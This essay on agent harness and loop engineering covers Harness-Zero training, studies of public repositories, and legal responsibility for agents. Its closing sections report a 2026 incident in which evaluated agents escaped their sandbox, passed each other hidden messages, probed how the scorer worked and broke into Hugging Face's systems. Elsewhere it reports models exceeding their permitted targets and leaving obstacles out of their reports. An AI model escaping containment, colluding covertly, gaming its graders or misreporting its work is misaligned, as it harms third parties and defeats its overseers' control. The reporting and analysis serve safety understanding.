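The same happened to parts of the harness that built whole applications with a separate evaluator. For Opus 4.5, an engineer had divided the work into sprints of one feature each, with a planner to write the specification and the evaluator to grade every sprint. When the harness and a single agent each built the video-game maker, the harness cost over 20 times as much, but it produced a playable game, while the single agent's game did not respond to the controls.

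The engineer first tried to simplify the harness by cutting it back drastically, but could not match the old results or tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. Opus 4.6 came out during this work and could build for more than two hours while staying coherent, so the sprints were no longer needed. The engineer kept the planner because the model attempted a much smaller application without it.

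The evaluator's value now depended on the task. It was a waste of money for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone. But on a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator still found that the record button didn't work and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. This is one engineer's account of a few projects, without scores, but it suggests that builders might maintain a harness by removing one part with each new model, running realistic tasks, and restoring the part if the results get worse.

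Models can now also write some of the tools that a builder would once have supplied. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a more elaborate harness with a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, plus a script to compare its predictions with what it saw.

### Training a model inside its harness

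Developers have also made some harness functions part of post-training. Willison (2026), in *How I think about Codex*, quotes Gabriel Chua of OpenAI as writing that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness." According to Chua, the model learns to use the harness's tools, loop, compaction and repeated checking, and OpenAI shapes the harness around how the model plans and recovers from mistakes. Willison had not seen anyone inside OpenAI acknowledge this before.

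A model trained this way needs fewer instructions in its own harness, but it may do worse in another. GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score is one example. Ye and colleagues produced a more extreme one. They trained the small Qwen model on records of a stronger model solving chemistry problems with special tools, then tested it without those tools. Its score fell from 12% to 3%. It kept trying to call the missing tools, often until it ran out of turns.

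Ye and colleagues cite a controlled study of coding agents by Le and colleagues, which found that training with feedback from several harnesses did not help the model in a simple harness it had never used. In the same study, changing the harness at test time affected performance more than the training method did.

A familiar harness is not always the best one, though. Opus 4.6 did better on Terminal-Bench in a custom harness than in Anthropic's own, and Trivedy thinks it could have scored higher in LangChain's if the team had tuned that harness for Opus as it did for GPT-5.2-Codex. For a company that rents its models, familiarity and tuning both make switching suppliers more work than changing a name in a settings file.

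### Harness-Zero

Ye and colleagues asked whether training could help a model keep the benefits of a specialised harness after the harness was removed. Because the model would no longer have the harness's tools, their method, Harness-Zero, uses a second model to turn the harness's guidance into actions that the first can carry out with a plain command line.

1. An agent develops a specialised harness for each field by studying failures on training tasks. The researchers then adapt its tools, rules and notes into a private guide for a reviewer.
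2. The small Qwen model, the student, attempts the training tasks with only a command line. A reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads each response before the harness runs it. It lets sound responses through and makes the smallest correction it can to the others.
3. The harness runs the accepted response, and the result goes into the student's record. The review itself stays out.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student on these records, then test it with no reviewer and no specialised harness.

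For example, the student may report that a spreadsheet is finished without having opened the saved file. The reviewer replaces that report with a short program that opens and checks the file. The student's record then shows the check and its result as if the student had written the program itself. The reviewer can't see the correct answers or inspect the student's files, so it also has to rely on commands that the student could have used.

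| Qwen3.5-9B (% of tasks) | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| With the specialised harness | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| After Harness-Zero, command line only | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |

The trained models scored slightly higher than the harness on average (44.3% against 41.7%) and used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens, because they no longer needed its instructions in every call. A single model trained on all three fields averaged 35.8%. The tests were small, with one run each on 100 spreadsheets, 100 chemistry problems and 56 groups of app tasks, so the lead over the harness is uncertain, but the gain over the untrained model is much larger.

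Chemistry was the exception. The task is to work out which ingredients could produce a given molecule, and the specialised harness supplied facts about reactions and a program that checks whether a proposed molecule is valid. Ye and colleagues conclude that procedures, like inspecting a file before editing it, are easier to train into a model than deep knowledge of a subject.

The training gains depended on the guide. With it, the student's chemistry score reached 30%, while review with an empty guide left it at 11%. Giving the reviewer the correct answers produced nearly perfect training records, but the student scored only 15%, probably because the corrections were shortcuts to particular answers. The method needs a strong reviewer and can't transfer functions like compaction, which happen outside the model's responses. The trained student still ran in a harness, though a very small one.

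### Temporary repairs or lasting gains

These results bear on a dispute about what harnesses are for. One position is that they mostly repair faults in current models. Trivedy says this of guardrails such as the code that interrupts repeated edits, which "will almost surely dissolve over time". This has already happened to Anthropic's resets.

Harrison Chase, who runs the company Trivedy works for, instead advises anyone who wants better agents to "keep improving the system around the model", in a quote published by NVIDIA. The quote accompanied a version of LangChain's harness tuned for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA says matched the best closed models on business tasks at a tenth of the cost, without retraining. Both companies had a commercial interest in the result, and the benchmark was LangChain's. Anthropic's engineer takes a similar view for a different reason, arguing that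 as models improve, people give them harder tasks that need new kinds of harness, so the range of useful designs "doesn't shrink" but moves.

Ye and colleagues' tests on stronger models partly support both positions. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the harnesses developed for the small Qwen model. Its score fell from 96.4% to 94.6% on the app tasks, rose by one point on spreadsheets, and rose from 50% to 66% in chemistry. The procedures that Qwen needed were mostly redundant for a strong model, but the chemical knowledge and checking tools still helped. Fixes to a model's working habits therefore seem likely to become unnecessary sooner than tools that give it something it doesn't have.

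### Whether enforcement can move into the model

Vaykhansky and Shaket of the software company Red Hat proposed a different division in November 2026, in an article also called *Agent Harness Engineering*. They argue that capabilities move into the model, while permissions, sandboxing and policy must stay outside it as infrastructure. Red Hat sells infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The article begins with the July incident in which agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows why capable models need limits, but also that limits placed outside the model can fail.

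Training can move some restraint into a model. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Changing the model made this difference, so permission and policy don't have to work only from outside it.

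Harness-Zero gives a more direct comparison, because some of the behaviour it trained into the model began as middleware rules. The researchers selected tasks where the untrained model followed a rule only with the specialised harness, then counted how often the trained model followed it without that harness. The trained model left non-empty cells unchanged in 24 of 26 spreadsheet tasks and avoided repeating failed calls in 22 of 31 app tasks. Across all the middleware rules, the rate ranged from 71% to 100%.

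That was enough for getting work done, and the trained model beat the harness on both spreadsheets and apps. Training would be a poor way to enforce a strict rule, though. If one of those cells held a figure that nobody may change, a user would not accept 24 out of 26, and a few lines of code could refuse every such edit they detected. The model was small and the rules concerned the quality of its work, so a frontier model trained on safety rules would probably do much better. It would still sometimes fail, and a particular rule can become less reliable even when the average score rises.

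Even a reliable model needs something outside it to store permissions. Every customer gets the same weights, but whether an agent may open the payroll depends on who is using it and what their manager decided last week. As with BudgetBuddy's rule on financial advice, the developer can train the model to respect these permissions but can't train in the permissions themselves.

Some behaviour fits neither side of Red Hat's division. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. It addressed the regression in the harness, so functions do not move only towards the model. However, a model can fail to follow instructions. Because a harness records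 every tool call, it could instead attach a list of failed calls to the agent's final report, though users would still have to work out which failures mattered or rely on the model to tell them.

Permissions and sandboxes also need revising as models improve, because a limit designed around what an older model could do may no longer contain a newer one. This worry led Anthropic to move credentials out of the sandbox. An outdated limit is therefore riskier than one of Anthropic's resets that a newer model no longer needs, which wastes only time and money.

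The question is more pressing when agents edit harnesses. Lin and colleagues let their agent rewrite the prompts, tools, middleware and memory, but made the grading program and the model's settings read-only. Otherwise the agent could have raised its score by disabling the grader, switching to a stronger model or giving itself more time to reason. They describe the system as a research prototype with incomplete protection against misuse.

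## From June 2026: loop engineering, and how far practice follows the words

In the harness experiment by Lin and colleagues, a program rather than a person started each agent in every round. In June 2026, developers named this way of working loop engineering.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in an interview published on 2 June that he no longer prompted Claude. "My job is to write loops," he said. According to WorkOS, which presented the event, Claude Code had written perhaps 10% to 20% of his code when the project began in late 2024. On 7 June Peter Steinberger, who wrote OpenClaw, told developers to design "loops that prompt your agents". He had evidently said this before, since he called it a "monthly reminder", but Lulla and colleagues report that this post had more than eight million views by mid-July. The engineer Addy Osmani supplied the name the same day. His blog post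 *Loop Engineering* defines the practice as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent".

A loop in this sense is a program outside the agent loop that starts the agent, checks the result, and then either stops or starts the agent again. Lulla and colleagues arrange the four terms by what each deals with: prompt engineering with one instruction, context engineering with one model call, harness engineering with one agent loop, and loop engineering with repeated agent loops.

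### The Ralph loop

The practice is about a year older than the name. In July 2025 Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, described a technique named after a character in *The Simpsons*. At its simplest it is one line for the command shell:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line sends a file of instructions to a coding agent, waits for the agent to stop, and sends the file again, repeating this indefinitely. Each pass starts with an empty context window. The instructions tell the agent to read the project's specifications and a plan file, choose the most important unfinished item, write the code, run the tests for it and update the plan for the next pass. Huntley insists on one item per pass because he finds that results get worse as the context window fills.

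Huntley used Ralph to build a programming language called Cursed, and he has written about what went wrong. Some mornings he woke to code that didn't compile and had to decide whether to rescue the night's work or throw it away. A month into the project, he found that his specification defined one keyword twice, for conflicting purposes, which had wasted a lot of time. The shell line has no stopping condition or spending limit, so Huntley had to watch the loop and enforce both himself.

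An early user had similar trouble. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) recalls seeing Huntley present the technique at a meetup in June 2025. He later had a loop reorganise a project's web code for six hours. His colleagues liked the result, but it soon conflicted with other people's changes and they never merged it. He now prefers a loop that makes one small improvement each night.

Companies then built the idea into their products. In December 2025 Anthropic released a Ralph plugin, which uses a hook to give the agent the same prompt again whenever it tries to stop. Dex complained that this missed the point, which was to split work into small pieces with a fresh context window for each. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page lists 196,527 installs, though installs don't measure continued use. By May 2026 Claude Code also had two built-in commands: `/loop`, which repeats a prompt at intervals,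 and `/goal`, which keeps the agent working until it meets a stated condition.

### One failing build

Many software teams have a server that builds their program and runs its tests after every change. Suppose a change to the online shop's tax calculation makes the refund test fail at two in the morning. The details below are invented, but the parts of the loop are those that Osmani and other writers recommend.

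1. The failed build is the trigger. It starts a script, which gives an agent the error log and its own copy of the code, so that it can't collide with other agents.
2. The agent reads the stored state, a file in which earlier runs recorded what they tried. It learns that rerunning the test last week did not help.
3. It works until it meets the stop condition, which is that every test passes and no test has changed. It also gives up if two attempts in a row bring no improvement.
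4. An independent checker, a second agent with different instructions, reads the proposed fix. It rejects one that simply returns the figure the test expects.
5. The script enforces a budget of ten turns and a fixed number of tokens.
6. If the budget runs out, or the fix touches payments, the script escalates the problem to a person. Otherwise it opens a pull request for someone to review in the morning. In both cases it adds the outcome to the state file.

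The stop condition is separate from the checker. With `/goal`, a second model decides whether the agent may stop, but Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, points out that this model only reads the conversation to see whether the agent has met the stated rules and doesn't judge the code. In the example, it would accept the fix that returns the expected figure, because every test would pass. André Lindenberg, who also writes about loops, warns that a loop "satisfies the gate you wrote", which may not be what you wanted.

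The checker can fail too. Practitioners describe "verifier theater", in which the second agent approves work without really checking it. Anthropic's evaluator was also too lenient at first.

Budgets matter because nobody is monitoring what the loop spends. Lulla and colleagues cite a report of a build-repairing loop that used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. If that figure counts repeated text each time it is sent, it equals only about two sessions as long as the 38-call tax example, so even a modest loop could reach it.

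Loops also need tasks for which someone can state what counts as finished. Osmani's example of a bad goal is to keep going until a design "is good".

### The search for loops in 36,710 repositories

Lulla and colleagues first reviewed 11 sources by practitioners, including blog posts, newsletters and a podcast. The sources agreed on the parts of a good loop, but several of them built on Osmani's posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Their claims of success were large and came from the people involved. An engineer at the payments company Stripe said its internal agents produced about 1,300 pull requests a week, and Osmani reported that Mozilla had used a loop to produce 423 security fixes for Firefox in a month. Lulla and colleagues knew of no published study or dataset that supported these numbers, and found no systematic evidence of the benefits in any of the 11 sources.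 They have designed a test of loops but haven't run it yet, so their work doesn't show whether loops succeed or fail.

They also measured how many projects use loops, starting with 36,710 public repositories from *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), which covers actively maintained software projects in ten programming languages. Removing duplicates and projects that had disappeared left 36,487.

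On 19 August 2026 they searched these for files that start any of eight coding agents on a schedule or after an event, leaving out files that need a person to start every run. They also checked the history of context files and state files for signs of a loop, such as regular updates written mostly by an agent. This gave them 256 repositories to inspect. One Claude model judged whether each repository ran a loop, a second tried to refute that judgement, and one researcher made the final decision using archived records of the runs.

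Loops were confirmed in 217 repositories, or 0.59%. None were found in 33, and six remained undecided. Of the 217, 189 used Claude Code.

Few of these loops resemble the failing-build example. In 180 of them, events in the repository set off most of the runs, and the agent usually reviewed a new pull request. Another 21 ran mainly on a schedule and 15 did both. (The last one ran until its trigger file broke.) The other parts of a loop were much harder to find than triggers:

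| Part of a loop | Repositories where the file search found it | Repositories where Claude Code noted it, out of the 256 inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 242 | – |
| Goal or stop condition | 0 | 55 |
| Stored state | 0 | 35 |
| Independent checker | 0 | 76 |
| Budget | 0 | 101 |
| Human approval or escalation | 13 | – |

The two counts differ partly because the search looked for particular phrases and file names, while Claude Code also read the prompts and run records. Even by Claude Code's higher count, fewer than a third of the repositories had a checker. An agent that only comments on pull requests needs one less, since it changes nothing itself.

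The search could have missed many loops. Claude Code's `/loop` command and schedules on a developer's own computer leave no trace in a repository, so the search would miss Osmani's use of `/loop` to check his own popular open-source project. Private company systems like Stripe's were outside the sample. GitHub also lets individual users request automatic reviews through a personal setting, which the researchers did not count as a project's choice. They looked only at each project's main branch, and one of the confirmed loops kept its memory on a different branch. They did not inspect a sample of the repositories without matches, so the number of missed loops is unknown.

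So the 0.59% is best read as the share of established open-source projects that visibly run agents without a person starting them. It is weak evidence of how common this is at companies or among individual developers, who may be the heaviest users.

### What projects write and what harness builders ship

An overlapping team asked the same kind of question about harness engineering. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) searched 32,564 repositories in February 2026 and found files that configure a coding agent in 2,853 of them, about 9%.

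Of those 2,853 repositories, 90.6% had a context file, and often nothing else. Only 158 had skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent can load when a task calls for them. A skill can include scripts for the agent to run, but 514 of the 601 skills contained nothing beyond the main instructions. Only 131 repositories defined their own sub-agents. Galster and colleagues conclude that harness engineering in open source is "mostly context engineering".

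The sample favours older projects because the researchers required each one to predate 2024, to avoid projects built around agents from the start. That rule would have excluded OpenAI's million-line product even if it had been public. The researchers also counted files rather than measuring use, although 72% of the repositories contained changes credited to an AI tool.

More importantly, Galster and colleagues counted only files made for agents. OpenAI's team turned a written rule into a linter, which the study would have treated as an ordinary part of the project. Some of the projects may therefore do more of what Böckeler calls harness engineering than the count shows. And Hashimoto, who named the practice, often just adds a line to AGENTS.md, so by his standard many of the projects already do it.

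Barbaste and colleagues found a shift from prompts into configuration between April and July 2026, which seems to be the opposite trend. Their main example is about commits, which are changes saved to a project's history. The instructions for Codex and Mistral Vibe had both included a rule against the model committing on its own. By July, Mistral Vibe's instructions had replaced the rule with an explanation of how to commit, and Codex's instructions for its newest models did not mention commits.

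This example doesn't fully support the conclusion. Barbaste and colleagues write in one place that a setting took over the function of the Codex rule, but in another that the setting was no longer in use by July. The rule seems to have simply disappeared, perhaps because, as they suggest, newer models behave well enough without it.

They have better evidence that enforced controls were increasing. In the same three months, Codex added hooks with the same event names as Claude Code's, and Mistral Vibe added hooks that can refuse an action. Codex also began letting company administrators set limits that users and projects can't override. The number of harnesses in which a model reviews approval requests rose from one to two. So harness builders were adding controls in code while dropping some rules from their prompts, but the new controls didn't necessarily enforce the dropped rules.

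Some prompts also describe checks that don't exist. OpenCode tells the model that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that enforces this.

The two studies are compatible because Galster and colleagues examined what projects add to a coding agent, while Barbaste and colleagues examined what the makers of these agents ship. A project that adds only a CLAUDE.md file is still subject to all of Claude Code's permission rules. The maker can spend months on a control because every customer will use it, whereas a volunteer maintainer with a spare afternoon is more likely to write a page of text. The studies' dates also differ, and projects may have added more since February.

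This does not cover rules specific to one project, such as keeping the old tax rate on old invoices. No harness maker will build a check for such a rule, so it usually stays in a context file.

### "A renamed cron job"

Some experienced engineers think loop engineering is just "a renamed cron job", referring to cron, a program that has run commands on a schedule since the 1970s. The journalist Gergely Orosz asked practitioners what they meant by the term and got about 210 replies. According to Lulla and colleagues, he concluded that most of the concrete examples were scheduled or event-triggered jobs, now carried out by a more capable worker.

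The repository study supports him on this point. All but one of the 323 triggers the search matched used GitHub Actions, an ordinary service for running scripts automatically. One commenter argued that an agent on a schedule is only a workflow until the result of one run affects the next. By that stricter definition there would be even fewer loops, since many automatic reviewers may not qualify.

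The best reply is that an agent, unlike a scheduled backup, may do something different each time it runs, including something nobody wanted. Whoever writes a backup can test it once and mostly forget it, whereas an agent needs a stop condition, a checker and a budget. This is a good reason to design such jobs differently, but a weaker reason to think that a new discipline has appeared, especially since few of the loops in the repositories had all three.

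Orosz thought the term already seemed "as good as obsolete" for most developers, because `/loop` and `/goal` were now built in. Lulla and colleagues answer that developers who use those commands still have to design the loop. Both could be right, since developers may no longer need the shell scripts but still have to decide when an agent should stop.

Others suspect the motives behind the name. Loops use a lot of tokens, and Cherny works for a company that sells them. Orosz discusses this suspicion under the heading "tokenmaxxing". But Huntley's shell line came before the vendors' commands, and Osmani warned about the cost and said he was sceptical in his first post on loop engineering. A seller's interest is a reason to want better evidence than the seller's own numbers, though it doesn't show that loops fail. Developers' impressions aren't enough evidence either. In a randomised trial that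 Lulla and colleagues cite, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, although the developers believed they had worked faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

Within six weeks, people were discussing a new term, "graph engineering". On 17 July Steinberger asked whether people were still talking about loops or had moved on to graphs, and within hours the engineer Hamel Husain published "Loop Engineering Is Dead. Enter Graph Engineering". A week later Lindenberg described the idea as connecting several loops whose specialised agents share information. These posts show that people were discussing the term, but not that they were using it for their work. Lulla and colleagues suggest experiments on graph engineering but did not count projects that practise it.

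Here too, the practice came before the name. In April, *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) described how the coding company Cursor divides long jobs among planners that create tasks, workers that carry them out, and judges that decide when a round is finished.

### Review when nobody is watching

Scheduled work can run when nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, so the Claude Code team suggests leaving approvals to auto mode's classifier. A person then checks the work at the end of the job, usually when a pull request is waiting, instead of before each action.

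That check works only if someone has time to do it. Commenters in Orosz's discussion said agents running overnight can open more pull requests than a team can read, and that tired reviewers turn into a "rubber stamp". These are anecdotes, but they match the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured with permission prompts.

Cherny describes the same pressure at Anthropic. In Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026), he says the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing it, and that several Claude agents with different perspectives now help with reviews. He says they "catch pretty much every bug", though this is the company's assessment of its own product. Entrepreneur's *The Man Behind Anthropic’s Claude Code Hasn’t Written a Line of Code* reports that he was managing "maybe a few hundred" agents on the morning he spoke, and that he sometimes oversees tens of thousands.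 If he divided an eight-hour day equally among 300 agents, each would get 96 seconds.

Open-source projects also seem to be handing over some reviewing, since most of the loops that Lulla and colleagues confirmed are used to review pull requests. The researchers did not measure whether maintainers then read the code less carefully. An automatic first review could free a maintainer to concentrate on the difficult parts, or it could make the whole change look already checked.

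Osmani keeps to about five agents at a time and watches them closely when the work involves security or money. Even so, he once nearly published new features that an agent had prepared after studying competing products. He had read the agent's research but not looked closely at the code. When he did, he decided the features would complicate the product for little gain. No test would have caught this, because the code could have worked as intended.

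He has had more success with rules that don't require taste. His project received up to 80 or 90 pull requests a day and doesn't accept translations, so a scheduled agent can close translation pull requests, leaving him fewer to read. Other practitioners recommend starting with loops that only report what they find, and letting them act unattended once the checker has proved reliable. Lulla and colleagues found no statement of how much freedom the loops had in any of the repositories they inspected.

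Someone also has to check that a loop is doing anything. One project's records showed 6,290 runs of a workflow meant to have an agent sort incoming bug reports. The search for reports was returning nothing, and the agent hadn't started in any of the runs the researchers checked.

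## 2026: dividing responsibility among model developers, harness builders and deployers

When an agent does damage in an unattended loop, at least three parties may have contributed. One company trained the model, another may have written the harness, and a deployer set the agent running and decided what it could access. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026, describes how the company thinks each part of an agent contributes to its safety.

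### Four parts, and two meanings of "guardrail"

Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The tools are services the agent can use, such as email or an expense system. The environment is the product and computer the agent runs on, plus the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. Anthropic thinks most policy discussion concentrates on the model. It argues that this is too narrow because a well-trained model can still do harm through a badly configured harness, a tool that allows too much or an exposed environment. Yue's inbox supports this argument, since a read-only account would have protected her mail whatever the model did.

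In this account, the harness is "the instructions, and the guardrails, that the model operates under". Anthropic's example is an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. The harness might require Claude to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or to get the user's confirmation before submitting expenses. Anthropic doesn't say in the example whether these rules are sentences in a prompt or checks in code.

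A confirmation rule written in the system prompt would only be a request, whereas the "needs approval" setting in Anthropic's own apps makes code hold the claim until the user agrees. If a company asks its supplier whether the harness requires confirmation, the supplier could truthfully say "yes" in either case.

The hundred-dollar rule is harder to enforce. Code can compare an amount with $100, but Claude reads the amount from a photograph. If it misreads $190 as $90, the check works as designed and the claim goes through. The firmest limit in the example is in the employer's expense system, which Anthropic doesn't control and which rejects a hotel charge above the nightly cap.

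### Whether customers get too much of the work

Anthropic says its safeguards are no guarantee, even in combination. It therefore encourages customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent and where they let it run.

There is a good case for this, because only the employer knows whether an expense agent should have access to payroll. Anthropic also does some of the work itself by training Claude on ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude stops to check with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often, so the training seems to add some caution that users don't.

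The case against holding customers responsible is that they choose among options someone else designed. In Claude Code, Anthropic makes the model, the harness, the built-in tools and the default permissions. A customer can't inspect the weights, and one who keeps the defaults relies on Anthropic's judgement. People also sometimes choose badly. Most of Anthropic's paid testers, for example, approved a dangerous command.

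Customers also have trouble choosing carefully because, as Anthropic itself pointed out in April, there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection or how reliably they admit uncertainty. Each company used its own tests, and nobody independently verified the results. Deployers should make the decisions about access, because they have the necessary knowledge. It is less fair to expect them to judge how far a model will resist an attack, when the developer has most of the evidence.

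Anthropic wants standards bodies such as NIST, the American standards institute, to maintain shared benchmarks. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on securing agents, covering both the model and the scaffolding software around it, and Anthropic sent a submission. NIST can publish tests and guidance, but it cannot require companies to use them.

### What developers ask of builders

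The large developers' usage policies deal mainly with what people use a model for, such as fraud or weapons, and less with how to build a harness. Some add requirements for particular kinds of work. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review advice in fields such as law and medicine before it reaches consumers.

Advice on building agents is more detailed but usually optional. OpenAI's 2025 guide to building agents suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk by whether it can change anything, whether the change can be undone and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger a pause or a request to a person.

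Google made one such step compulsory when it released a Gemini model for operating web browsers in October 2025. According to the documentation, the model may mark an action as needing confirmation, and the builder's code must then ask the user. Google's terms forbid builders to bypass the request. The harness enforces the pause, but only if the model recognises the risk, and that part remains Google's responsibility.

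By August 2026 OpenAI was asking for much more. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI advised organisations to protect each security objective with several independent controls, and to have their own AI agents continuously attack their systems to look for gaps. A bank could do this, but a shop with ten employees probably couldn't and would depend on whatever protections its supplier had built in.

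### Where the law places duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train very large models, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. A similar Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028. All three laws place their duties on large developers of frontier models, so a company that rents a model and builds a powerful agent around it appears to fall outside them.

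The European Union's AI Act instead distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use a system in their professional work. Under the Act's preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A company that wraps someone else's model in its own harness and sells the result is therefore the provider of that system, and the model's developer must give that company technical documentation.

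| Party | California, New York and Illinois laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer of a frontier model | Safety framework and incident reports; audits in Illinois | Duties for general-purpose models, including documentation for builders |
| Company selling an agent built on a rented model | No specific duties | Provider of an AI system; most duties apply only to high-risk uses |
| Volunteer publishing a free harness without a model | No specific duties | Probably none |
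| Organisation using the agent | No specific duties | Deployer; most duties apply only to high-risk uses |

For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. A deployer that substantially modifies the system can also become subject to the provider's duties. An ordinary coding agent is usually not high-risk, so the Act identifies who is responsible for its harness but requires little of them.

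A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for some harms, including the destruction of data they don't use for work, but excludes free, open-source software developed outside a business. If a commercial assistant emptied someone's private inbox, its maker might have to pay, but a volunteer who wrote a free harness usually would not. In the United States, someone harmed by a separately built harness would mostly have to rely on contracts and general law, such as negligence law.

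### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was the model developer, harness builder and deployer when its agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models and datasets, in July 2026.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but could fetch software through an internal package service. Agents found flaws in that service and used it to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

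Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that came looking for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

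OpenAI and METR differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They could already produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. If METR is right, better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

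METR's investigation had its own limits. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, though the agents were often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. The investigation didn't cover how OpenAI's staff handled the incident, so METR's silence on that subject doesn't clear the company.

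### Which layer each account blames

OpenAI finds faults in almost every part of the system. It blames the model's training, which had sometimes rewarded cheating, tampering with the surroundings and secret communication between agents. It also blames unknown flaws in the package service, which is part of the environment.

The harness was at fault mostly because the agents ran without the system prompts, automatic reviewer and other protections that OpenAI's customers get. In a test built afterwards, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. This is strong evidence that a model's surroundings matter, but it doesn't show whether enforced limits or written requests caused the drop, because OpenAI added the harness and the prompt together.

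Two causes don't clearly belong to any of Anthropic's four parts. One was that the test included impossible tasks, which its developers had not intended. The other was how people responded to warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, the leaders handling the response did not understand the significance of the messages, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not run them on this test. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

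Outside commentators put more weight on these human decisions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's advice to use several independent controls fits this case better than Red Hat's call to enforce policy as infrastructure, because the sandbox was infrastructure too.

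According to The Decoder, METR has called on companies to log incidents of misbehaviour and trace the serious ones to conditions in both training and deployment, ideally with independent researchers. Examining both would discourage developers and deployers from putting all the blame on each other.

### California's suit

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports go to the state, so the public might not have learned of the break-in even if the duty had applied. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED he still considers it strong but thinks the work isn't finished.

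California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older and broader laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

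The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

California Attorney General Bonta holds whoever builds and runs an AI system responsible for the damage it does, and does not divide the blame by layer. He said OpenAI built the models, tested them without adequate controls and failed to contain them. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

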